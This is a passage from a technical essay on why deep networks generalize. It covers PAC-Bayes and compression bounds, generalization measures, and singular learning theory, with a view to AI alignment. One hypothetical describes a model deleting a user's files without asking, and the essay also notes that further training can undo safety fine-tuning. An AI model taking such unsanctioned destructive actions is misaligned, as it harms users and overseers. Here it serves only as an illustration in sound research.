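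VC dimension and *uniform stability* have the same defect. Uniform stability limits how much a learner's output can change when one training example changes. It ignores how the labels relate to the pictures, so it cannot distinguish the run that learned from the run that memorized.

### Restricting the guarantee to what training finds

An obvious fix is to exclude the functions that gradient descent never returns. Many researchers tried this after 2016, usually by replacing the number of weights in a bound with a measure of the weights' size or of how far they moved during training.

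Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of the resulting bounds on networks trained to read handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut test error to 37% and made the bounds almost five times as large. A bound that grows while test error falls is clearly missing something about why the network generalizes, although the bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

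They then proved that in some cases no repair of this kind can work. Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label, and a very large number of noise coordinates that have nothing to do with it. Gradient descent learns the signal, but it also stores the sum of the noise in all the training examples. A positive score means that the classifier is right. With their settings, and about 1,000 noise coordinates for each training example, the scores work out as follows:

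- On a fresh example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the stored copy of its own noise adds about 32.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the stored noise subtracts about 32, so the classifier is wrong.

Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original noise, so a sample made entirely of reversed training examples is as typical a draw from the distribution as the training sample. The classifier gets every example in it wrong. Uniform convergence requires that, on all but a small fraction δ of samples, every function in the class has a loss close to its risk. The excluded samples must be the same for every function, but each classifier has its own bad sample, so some bad samples always remain. On each of these,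 the corresponding classifier has a loss of 1 even though its risk is close to zero.

The theorem applies even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm returns, all with a test error of at most ε. The best possible uniform bound is still at least 1−ε, which makes it vacuous.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

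That conjecture is still unproven for networks trained on real images. The theorem also covers only bounds that limit deviations in both directions, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the theorem extends to PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one direction only. Even without these limits, the result would apply only to one method of proof. The networks in their examples did have low risk, as measured on a fresh test sample.

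### Measures that should predict the gap

A complexity measure that is useless as a bound could still rank networks correctly, which would at least let developers predict which of two designs would generalize better.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main experiment varied seven choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three settings for each, which gives 2,187 networks. They trained each network to the same low training loss, then scored each measure by the Kendall rank correlation between its values and the networks' generalization gaps. The correlation is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair backwards.

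VC dimension scored −0.251. Deeper networks have a higher VC dimension, but in this experiment they usually had smaller gaps. A well-known bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.537, so it ordered about 77% of pairs incorrectly. The best results came from measures of *sharpness*, or how quickly the training loss rises when the weights are disturbed. One scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

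Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure that explains generalization should not fail completely whenever someone changes the width of the network, and a good average can hide such a failure. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each by its worst result across the different kinds of change. By that standard, none did better than chance, and for every measure there was some change for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

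Judging the measures by their worst case is a harsh standard, and the detailed results are more favorable. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and some based on PAC-Bayes were correct for a large share of the changes to width and depth. That might be good enough for a rule of thumb, but not for a general theory of why networks generalize.

Such a measure would also have mathematical limits. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with enough capacity to memorize their data, no bound computed only from the training sample and the learned function can be close to the true risk for all distributions and all learning algorithms. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a network has fitted the labels of 50,000 images. The labels of all other images could agree with the network, or they could be random. The sample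 and the network are identical in both cases, so the bound is the same. If it is valid when the other labels are random, it is far too high when they agree with the network.

A bound that also takes the learning algorithm into account can avoid this problem, but if the algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on every distribution. These theorems do not rule out a good measure for real photographs, which are a very special kind of data, but such a measure must contain some assumption about the data. Nobody seems to have found a dependable measure yet. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile.

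### Simple patterns first

The random-label experiments show what networks can do, which may differ from what they do with real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network from 100 random starting points, passing over the data only once each time. With real images, the networks almost always got some examples right, while others were consistently hard. With random noise as input, the differences in difficulty between examples were no larger than chance would produce. One would expect this if networks learn shared patterns first and memorize only what is left over.

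*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) suggests a mechanism, with an example small enough to solve by hand. A linear model with six weights, all starting at zero, learns from four examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another. Gradient descent averages the corrections from the four examples. Their corrections to the shared weight add up, so it moves four times as fast as each individual weight. When training ends, the shared weight is 0.8 and the four individual weights are 0.2. On an unseen fifth example whose correct answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. Without the shared feature, the model fits the four training examples equally well but predicts 0 for the fifth.

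On this account, whether a network learns or memorizes depends on the data as much as on the network. Arpit and colleagues similarly conclude that capacity measures that ignore the data set are unlikely to explain generalization. Their conclusion supports the sceptics' complaint about the classical bounds, but it also suggests that generalization can be explained.

Learning and memorizing can also coexist in one network. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly random labels until the networks had memorized those labels, then predicted the class of new images from the activity of a hidden layer. These predictions were often much more accurate than the network's own answers, and for one standard design they were more than twice as accurate in the most extreme case. Ketha and Ramaswamy still write that the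 field lacks a satisfactory understanding of why such large networks generalize.

### Wilson's reply

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) answers Zhang and colleagues most directly. Wilson argues that generalization never needed rethinking, because older theory already covers these cases. In his view, a learner can generalize with an enormous hypothesis class, and it was a mistake to think the class must be small. The learner only has to prefer simple functions among those that fit the data, a preference he calls a *soft inductive bias*.

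Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree, fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a line, the best fit under this penalty is the line, and the higher terms stay close to zero. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the higher terms and fits the noise perfectly. So a polynomial can memorize anything and still generalize, much like a deep network. Wilson also repeats the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is not a neural network. The Gaussian process also fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the share of random labels grows.

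The theory he has in mind charges for the function that the learner picked instead of for the whole class. Suppose that someone fixes a method of compressing networks before seeing the data, and that the trained network then takes up C bits. With probability at least 1−δ,

risk ≤ training loss + √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05 again, the second term is 0.236 if the network compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. A network with no training errors would have an error rate of at most 23.6%. Without compression, the small Inception takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and the bound is over 1,900%.

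The formula also separates learning from memorizing, which the classical bounds could not do. A random label with ten possible values contains 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them contain about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorized them must contain at least that many bits, since anyone with the network and the images could recover the labels. No method can be expected to compress the network below 166,000 bits, and at that size the bound is 107%. More data would not help, because the number of bits to memorize grows as fast as the number of examples.

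Zhang and colleagues concluded that these enormous models were not simple by any known formal measure. Wilson makes a good case that they are simple when measured by compressed size, and he cites a compression bound that limits the error rate of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. But in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights produces a small classifier with an excellent bound that does not carry over to the original classifier. A guarantee for a compressed network may likewise apply only to the compressed version.

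A larger gap in the reply is that the formula does not explain why training produces a network that compresses well, since C can be measured only after training. Wilson tentatively answers that in larger networks, simple solutions make up a greater share of the weight settings that fit the data. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. But he calls the stronger bias of large models toward simple solutions an open question, and says that research on how scale and other factors affect it is at an early stage.

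### Networks that memorize the same labels in different ways

In *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026), Attri and Guth asked what a network that has memorized random labels does with images it has never seen. They trained 20 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, 20 with the same set of random labels, and 20 on random pixels. Within each group, the copies differed only in their random starting weights.

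The copies trained on true labels mostly agreed about new images. The copies trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but as training went on, they disagreed more about new images while each became more confident. Across different starting points, these copies predicted each of the ten labels about equally often for a given new image.

So having the same data, the same design and almost no training errors did not determine what these networks did on other inputs. Networks trained on true labels behaved nearly alike, presumably because their inductive bias had a real pattern to work on. Agreement between copies is some evidence that they learned the same pattern, but that pattern may not be the intended one. For example, twenty cow detectors could all agree because they all learned to look for grass.

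Memorization also involved more than storing each example separately. If that were all a network did, the number of times it had to see each example would not depend on the size of the training set. According to the curve that Attri and Guth fitted for random labels, a network had to see each example about 59 times to memorize 95% of a set of 3,125, but only about 36 times for a set of 50,000. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that memorizing took longer with more data, though they used different networks and measured something slightly different. Attri and Guth do not know why their networks needed fewer repetitions on larger sets. They ran each of these configurations only once, on small networks, and do not claim that the findings carry over to larger models or other kinds of data.

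Nearly all the evidence for this objection comes from small image classifiers with far more weights than training examples. Wilson points out that many large language models are not overparameterized in this sense. That may make the original puzzle less pressing for them, but it does not provide a theory of what they will learn.

### Which job the objection damages

The objection weakens the theory's predictions most. Aligned-PAC learning needs an estimate of how many requirements a network must train on before it meets the rest. For the small Inception, with 32 bits per weight, the union-bound formula gives 1.8 billion requirements even at the loose tolerance of ε = 0.1. A network that can memorize 50,000 random labels might also satisfy a long list of training requirements one by one, without learning what the designers meant the list to convey. Ruling this out in advance would take knowledge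 of the network's inductive bias, which the classical theory does not describe.

The objection does not affect certification from fresh data. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish the network that learned from the one that memorized because they tested both on images neither had seen. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the small Inception's true error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the measured 14.25%, with 95% confidence. Neither this calculation nor the margin certificate depends on whether the network has memorized noise.

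Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a test of this kind gives a sharp estimate of risk but is almost useless as a theory of generalization, because it depends on every detail of the one network tested. Certification needs only the estimate. It is disputed whether a definition needs more, but "an error rate of at most 2% on this distribution" means the same thing whether or not anyone can explain how a network achieved it.

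## The case for PAC-Bayes bounds

Wilson's reply to the sceptics rests on a formula whose penalty depends on the particular network that training returned. PAC-Bayes theory generalizes this idea, and its central theorem goes back to work by David McAllester in 1999. The case for it is that learning theory can give meaningful guarantees about real networks when the penalty depends on the solution training found rather than on the whole class of networks it could have found.

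### What the theorem charges for

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to *randomized* classifiers. The learner returns a probability distribution Q over settings of the weights, called the *posterior*, and the system draws a new setting from Q for every input. The bounds also require a *prior*, a distribution P over settings that someone chooses before seeing the data. Despite the names, neither distribution has to represent anyone's beliefs, and Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

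The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average, over settings w drawn from Q, of ln( Q(w) / P(w) )

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q concentrates on settings that P treated as improbable. It is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. If Q is P restricted to some region, the KL divergence is ln(1/s), where s is the share of P's probability that lies in the region. Halving s therefore adds about 0.69 nats.

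With probability at least 1−δ over a sample of n independent examples, the following holds for every Q at once:

risk of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) )

With a KL of 5,000 nats, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(n/δ) is 13.8 and the second term is √(5,013.8 / 99,998), or 0.224. If the randomized network errs on 2% of its training examples, its true error rate is at most 24.4%. The calculation does not use the number of weights. The bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from.

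*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses a sharper form of the theorem, which limits the divergence between two biased coins, one whose probability of heads is the training error and one whose probability of heads is the true error. For a classifier with no training errors, this form lowers the 22.4% bound to 9.5%.

The sharper form also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence needed for memorization. Suppose a network has memorized 50,000 random ten-way labels, with no training errors and a risk of 90%. For any prior fixed in advance, the theorem then implies a KL divergence of at least 115,000 nats, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample. This is about 166,000 bits, which matches the figure Wilson's formula gives for the same labels.

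Compression bounds are the special case in which Q puts all its probability on one network. The KL is then ln(1/P(network)), and a prior that roughly halves the probability for each extra bit of compressed length leads to Wilson's formula. Under this prior, a KL of 5,000 nats corresponds to a network that compresses to about 900 bytes.

### The prior as a stated inductive bias

The theorem holds for every posterior, but only for a prior chosen independently of the sample. Someone who chose the prior after training could set it equal to the posterior. The KL would then be zero and the bound would add only 1.2 percentage points to the training error, so the network that memorized random labels would have a certified error rate of about 1%.

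Fixing the prior in advance prevents this. It also makes researchers' inductive bias explicit, because they must write down which solutions they favour before they see the data. The bound is small only if the data agree with that bias.

For neural networks, the prior is usually a normal distribution centred on some starting point, with the same standard deviation for every weight. Two things then cost nats:

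- Moving the centre. If a million weights each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total cost is 5,000 nats.
- Pinning weights down. Narrowing a weight's distribution to a tenth of its original width costs 1.81 nats. Doing so for a million weights costs 1.8 million nats, and with 50,000 examples the bound is over 400%. A budget of 5,000 nats is enough to pin down 2,766 weights.

A network with a million weights can therefore get a useful bound only if most of its weights can vary widely without raising the training error. In geometric terms, the solution must lie in a broad, flat region of low loss. (The same trade between fit and volume appears as the free energy in singular learning theory.)

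Critics object that the guarantee depends on the prior. Cao (2025) notes in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, citing Picard-Weibel and colleagues, that strong guarantees require a prior that puts enough probability on predictors that perform well. To keep the penalty below 10 percentage points with 50,000 examples, the posterior can diverge from the prior by at most about 986 nats. If the posterior is made by restricting the prior to good networks, the prior must give those networks at least one part in 10^428 of its probability. A prior can easily fall short of even this tiny share. If a good network needed the right sign on each of a million weights, and the prior treated both signs as equally likely, good networks would hold at most one part in 10^301,030.

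This dependence seems reasonable. For models that can memorize their data, no bound can be tight without some assumption about the data or the learning algorithm, and PAC-Bayes at least puts the assumption where people can inspect it. Alignment poses a further difficulty, though, because the usual priors describe weights, while designers care about behaviour. Nobody can tell by looking at a normal distribution over a million weights whether it favours detectors that respond to cows or to grass.

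### Bounds for networks people have trained

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose noticeably. This method does not work for large networks, because a single weight often has almost no effect on its own.

Dziugaite and Roy started from an ordinary trained network and used gradient descent to adjust the centre and spread of a distribution over each weight, minimizing the training loss plus the PAC-Bayes penalty. This finds a wide distribution of weight settings, nearly all of which still classify the training data well. They hypothesized that gradient descent finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a relatively large volume of solutions that are nearly as good.

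The theorem forbids choosing the width of the prior after seeing the data. But one can list the possible widths in advance and divide the failure probability δ among them, so that the bound holds for the whole list, and then use the data to choose a width from it. Choosing the hundredth width on such a list adds only 9.7 nats to a KL that can run to thousands.

On a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained PAC-Bayes bounds of 16% to 22% on the error rate of networks with up to millions of weights, trained on only tens of thousands of examples. The VC dimension gives a vacuous bound on this data for a network with just 72 units in its first layer. Dziugaite and Roy believed that theirs were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. But a simple test on held-out data gave much better guarantees.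 Its bounds were around 3%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were five to seven times as high.

The bounds also apply only to the randomized network, giving a limit on the average error when the weights are randomly perturbed, and not to the original trained network. Dziugaite and Roy could not scale the result to larger problems, according to *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2019).

Compression made non-vacuous bounds possible for larger problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reviews this work. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used compression to control the error of randomized networks. In two 2024 papers, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. They combined fine-tuning and compression with quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values.

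Than and Phan object that these guarantees apply to modified models, and that nobody generally controls how the modified model relates to the original. The objection doesn't apply if a company deploys the compressed model. If it deploys the original classifier, it can measure how often the two disagree. The original's error rate is at most the compressed model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured on fresh pictures without labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 pictures are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the company has labels for those pictures, it would do better to test the original directly.

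Than and Phan propose a bound for unmodified networks. They divide the input space into regions and calculate a penalty from how the training data are spread across them. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 600 million weights. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%.

The theorem cannot be right as stated, although it would be a major advance if it were. In the version they compute, the penalty depends only on the regions and the number of images in each, not on the network. With 1,281,167 images spread evenly over 200 regions and a total failure probability of 10%, the penalty is about 0.24 for any network, however it was trained. The Inception V3 that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels got 4.8% of its training labels wrong, so the bound implies an error rate of at most about 29%. Its actual error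 rate on the test images was 99.9%. In a valid bound on a trained network's risk, the penalty must depend on the network, the class it came from or how training selected it.

### Language models and the choice of data point

For a language model, the bound depends heavily on what counts as an example. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes 28 billion bits, or 19.4 billion nats, to describe. If each document is one example, about 970 billion documents are needed to bring the penalty down to 0.1. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is an example, 15 trillion tokens bring it down to 0.025.

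The basic theorem assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. Versions of the theorem for sequences get around this by bounding the model's expected loss on the next token in the contexts that occurred in the training text, rather than its loss on entirely new text.

The theorem also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but language models train on the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token, which has no upper limit. One remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a 1% share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss then cannot exceed 15.4 nats, and rescaling turns the penalty of 0.025 into 0.39 nats per token. A penalty of this size still leaves the bound far from vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

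A bound on next-token loss is very little evidence about conduct, though. Suppose two models make the same predictions except on one token in 100,000, where the first asks for permission to delete a user's files and the second deletes them without asking. If the second model's loss is 10 nats higher on those tokens, its average loss is only 0.0001 nats higher. The penalty in the bound is about 3,900 times as large as that difference. Next-token loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so a model that predicts a swindler's letters perfectly scores very well.

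A team could choose a loss closer to what it cares about, such as the share of replies that a reviewer finds harmful, and the same theorem would apply to it.

### What the bounds could add to alignment

One promising use of PAC-Bayes is to combine it with Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement becomes an example, with a loss of 1 if the model violates it. If the team can measure violations exactly, the model's record on the training requirements is enough to bound the share of unseen requirements it violates.

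With a KL of 5,000 nats, about 251,000 requirements keep the PAC-Bayes penalty below 0.1, compared with 1.8 billion under the union bound for the small Inception network. The prior can be centred on a pretrained model, so that only the changes made during fine-tuning add to the KL, as long as the sampled requirements did not influence pretraining. If a team leaves the weights unchanged and only picks the best of 1,000 prompts that it wrote beforehand, the KL is at most 6.9 nats, and about 830 requirements are enough.

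These figures make precise the hope that pretraining reduces what people must supply. They are not a prediction, because nobody knows the size of the KL until training ends. At that point, a team could also run the margin certificate on 600 fresh requirements, so the PAC-Bayes calculation is most attractive when requirements are too expensive to hold any back for testing.

Papers that apply PAC-Bayes to alignment need to do more than substitute a new loss into an existing bound. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) do little more than that in the theoretical part of *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They train language models to prefer safe responses even when the weights most relevant to safety are perturbed. They found that perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss. If safe behaviour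 depends on so few weights, the bound's complexity penalty for specifying them precisely could be small.

The proof by Yang and colleagues doesn't establish this. It inserts a preference loss into the standard inequality, and no step requires the loss to relate to safety. It also places the prior on perturbations of the trained weights, so the prior is centred on a point that depends on the data. The bound therefore includes no penalty for how far the weights moved in training, and a model that had memorized random preferences could receive the same guarantee. They also report better results on safety benchmarks, and those results don't depend on the proof.

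### Feedback with limited capacity

Cao makes a more substantial addition by modelling where the training signal comes from. A person wants something, forms a judgement about it and expresses the judgement as feedback. Each stage can lose information, so a piece of feedback carries at most C nats about what the person wanted. Suppose there are M possible targets, all equally likely, and the loss is 1 for acting on the wrong one and 0 for acting on the right one. Then

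risk ≥ 1 − (C + ln 2) / ln M

With 1,024 targets and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that carries at most one bit, the risk is at least 0.8, regardless of the number of training examples.

The result is correct, but the floor fits a vague one-off request better than it fits lasting human values. In the model, each example has its own target, and the system gets one piece of feedback about it. If the 1,024 targets were instead value systems, and the person's values stayed the same, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify the right one.

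Cao pairs this floor with a PAC-Bayes ceiling. On average over samples, the KL is at most n·C plus terms for other information the learner may have absorbed. The bound divides the KL term by 2n, so the n cancels and the penalty stops shrinking as data accumulate. When C is one bit per label, the capacity term contributes 0.59. At 2 nats per label, or 2.9 bits, the ceiling is vacuous. More informative feedback therefore lowers the floor but raises the ceiling. An actual model's KL could be far below Cao's limit, so anyone who can compute it gets a better bound by using it.

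The upper bound also applies to the loss people can observe. To extend it to what they really want, Cao assumes that the expected true loss is at most α times the observable loss plus a constant β. If raters like flattering answers, β has to be large enough to cover the harm those answers do, and nobody can work out that harm from the ratings alone. This assumption, not the PAC-Bayes theorem, connects the bound to human intentions. Alternatively, Cao defines the observable loss as the expected true loss given the feedback. That makes the true and observable risks equal, but computing this loss requires knowing how feedback relates to values.

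### Prompts and mismatched objectives

In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) study a user who has a task in mind and can convey it only through a prompt. Their loss is the KL divergence from the answers the user would ideally want to the answers the system gives. They prove that prompts carrying too little information to tell tasks apart limit how low this loss can go, as do restrictions on what the system may answer.

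They illustrate the restrictions with a medical system that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, under a safety rule that caps the estimate. Say the cap is 50% and the right answer for some patients is 90%. The system's best answer for these patients is 50%, at a loss of 0.37 nats each. If one patient in ten is like this, the average loss is at least 0.037 nats, however much data the system has.

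This floor comes from a separate theorem, not from a term in their PAC-Bayes bound. The bound limits how far the true loss can exceed the loss measured on M tasks with N examples each. Its prior and posterior are distributions over prompts instead of weights. The bound has one penalty that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks only as M grows, so testing each task more thoroughly cannot make up for testing too few tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reached the same conclusion about requirements.

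The distinction between error that more data can remove and error that it cannot is useful, and renaming the loss would not have produced it. But the bound takes the intended behaviour as given. The test answers must come from the user's ideal distribution, and the formula for the measured loss includes the probability that distribution assigns to each answer. These probabilities cancel when a team compares prompts on the same test answers, so the team can choose the best prompt without knowing them. To quantify the risk, the team must know them, so somebody must already have specified the intended behaviour in full.

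The user's ideal may also differ from the designers' intention. If a user asks for help poisoning someone and the system refuses, the refusal raises the floor on that user's loss, just as the overcautious medical cap does. Designers who want the system to refuse would want that loss to stay above zero.

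## The case for singular learning theory

A detector that recognizes cows and one that recognizes grass can have the same training error and the same PAC-Bayes bound. A group of researchers around Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Simon Pepin Lehalleur, several of them at the research organisation Timaeus, thinks alignment needs a theory that predicts which one training will produce. They think *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is a start.

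### One function, many weight settings

One simple network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·tanh(bx) for an input x, where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. If the correct output is tanh(x), only a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are right. If the correct output is always zero, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is right. These settings form two crossing lines, and the crossing point is a *singularity*.

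In a large neural network, many different weight settings compute the same function. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged. Statisticians call a model *regular* if different settings always give different predictions and every small change to the weights shifts the predictions at a measurable rate. Neural networks fail both conditions, which makes them *singular*.

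The number of weights is a sensible measure of complexity for regular models, but for singular models Watanabe's theory instead uses the volume of weight settings around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. A smaller λ means that more settings come close to computing the same function as the solution.

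In a regular model with d weights, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting, so each weight can vary by an amount proportional to √ε and λ is d/2. The two-weight network has λ = 1, matching d/2, when the correct output is tanh(x), but λ = ½ when the correct output is zero. So a solution's complexity depends on what the network has to learn as well as its size.

Training rarely reaches the best setting overall. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how Lau and colleagues extended the definition to any local minimum by counting only the settings in a small ball around it. The resulting *local* learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates for the weights.

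### How the posterior trades fit against complexity

Watanabe's main results concern a Bayesian learner. It starts with a prior φ(w) over weight settings w and multiplies the prior by exp(−n·L_n(w)), where n is the number of examples and L_n(w) is the average training loss. The loss is the logarithmic one that language models train on. To find how much posterior probability ends up in a region U of weight space, one adds up this product over the region. The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of that total:

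F_n(U) = −ln ∫_U exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n·L_n(u) + λ·ln n

Here u is the best setting in U and λ is its local learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. The term n·L_n(u) charges for poor fit, and λ·ln n charges for complexity. (Up to a constant, λ·ln n is also the KL divergence that a PAC-Bayes bound would charge for restricting the prior to settings within 1/n of the lowest loss.)

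With a million examples, the complexity penalty is 6.9 million nats for a regular model with a million weights, but only 1,382 nats for a singular solution with a learning coefficient λ of 100.

Watanabe also showed that if such a learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by posterior probability, its expected loss on a fresh example exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the excess is 0.0001 nats. Using d/2 instead of λ, with d = 1 million, would give 0.5 nats. Like the earlier guarantees, this result covers fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data.

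In the cow detector example, suppose a grass rule with a learning coefficient of 100 and a cow rule with a learning coefficient of 110 fit a million farm pictures equally well. The fit terms cancel, so ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior odds in favour of the grass rule are n^(110−100), or 10^60 to one. With ten million farm pictures they rise to 10^70 to one, so collecting more data of the same kind shifts the odds further towards the unintended rule.

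Now suppose some pictures show cows on sand, so the data distinguish the rules. The grass rule has a loss of 0.011 and a coefficient of 100, and the cow rule has a loss of 0.010 and a coefficient of 200.

| Examples | Free energy, grass rule | Free energy, cow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,251 | 3,303 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,382 | 12,763 |
| 2,000,000 | 23,451 | 22,902 |

The odds switch from favouring the grass rule to favouring the cow rule when n/ln n = (200 − 100) / (0.011 − 0.010) = 100,000, or at about 1.4 million examples. At one million, they still favour the grass rule by about 10^166 to one, although the cow rule fits better.

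The cow rule already predicts better at that point. Adding λ/n to each loss gives 0.0102 for cows and 0.0111 for grass. By this measure the cow rule overtakes the grass rule at 100,000 examples, so for a long stretch after that the posterior concentrates on the worse predictor. This happens because the free energy sums a learner's losses over all the examples, including the early ones, when learning the complex rule still added a lot of loss.

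The intended rule is sometimes the simpler one, as it presumably is in the cats-and-dogs example from Aaronson and colleagues, where the alternative rule depends on the colour of a pixel. The free energy has no term for what the designers wanted, so a preference for low λ helps them when the intended rule is simpler and hurts them when it is more complex.

### Why equal performance is not enough

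Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, base their case for a new science of alignment on this indifference. They start with underspecification, which means that a training set usually allows many low-loss solutions, and these can use different internal computations. Two networks with equal training performance can therefore behave differently on new inputs, as the random-label networks of Attri and Guth did.

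The usual alignment methods choose among these solutions only indirectly, by changing the data. Developers fine-tune on examples of good behaviour or train on human preferences between answers, and the training process finds the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors call this indirect programming. Evaluations check the result only in situations that somebody thought to include.

Their most original argument is that a model can learn the wrong behaviour even from data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly. If ideal conduct were the unique best fit to a constitution and thousands of pages of rules, a model could still settle on a shortcut that handles most cases, because the shortcut is simpler and the sample is finite. The calculation with the grass rule shows how this can happen. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot tends to give up performance for lower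 complexity, which would make the problem worse.

Other researchers have shown that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods create shallow structures, which may break under distribution shift while the model's capabilities survive.

Proponents want researchers to give interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) a mathematical basis, so that they can understand a network's internal structure. They also want researchers to work out which data produce which structures, so that they can shape that structure through training. *Patterning* (2026) pursues this second goal, and treats the learning coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

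It is hard to dispute that equal scores can hide different computations, but the conclusion that alignment *requires* a theory of those computations is a much stronger claim. The paper answers the objection that trial and error has been enough so far by comparing AI to steam engines, which engineers built by tinkering until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary for safety. The analogy is reasonable for systems that will operate far outside tested conditions, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory will do for AI what thermodynamics did for steam engines. The paper also concedes it is quite plausible that the understanding it calls for is out of reach.

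### Estimating a learning coefficient

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. Theorists are still deriving *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), partly because an earlier formula can be far from the known values. Experimenters instead estimate λ by disturbing a trained network and watching its loss:

1. Start from the trained weights w\*, and measure their loss L_n(w\*).
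2. Take repeated gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards w\*. This procedure, *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, draws approximate samples from the posterior near w\*.
3. Average the loss over the samples, subtract L_n(w\*), and multiply by nβ, where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering.

A simple calculation shows why this recovers λ. Random movement in a direction where the loss rises quadratically increases the loss, multiplied by nβ, by ½ on average, while movement in a direction where the loss never changes adds nothing. The result for a regular model with d weights is therefore d/2, and each completely free direction lowers it by ½.

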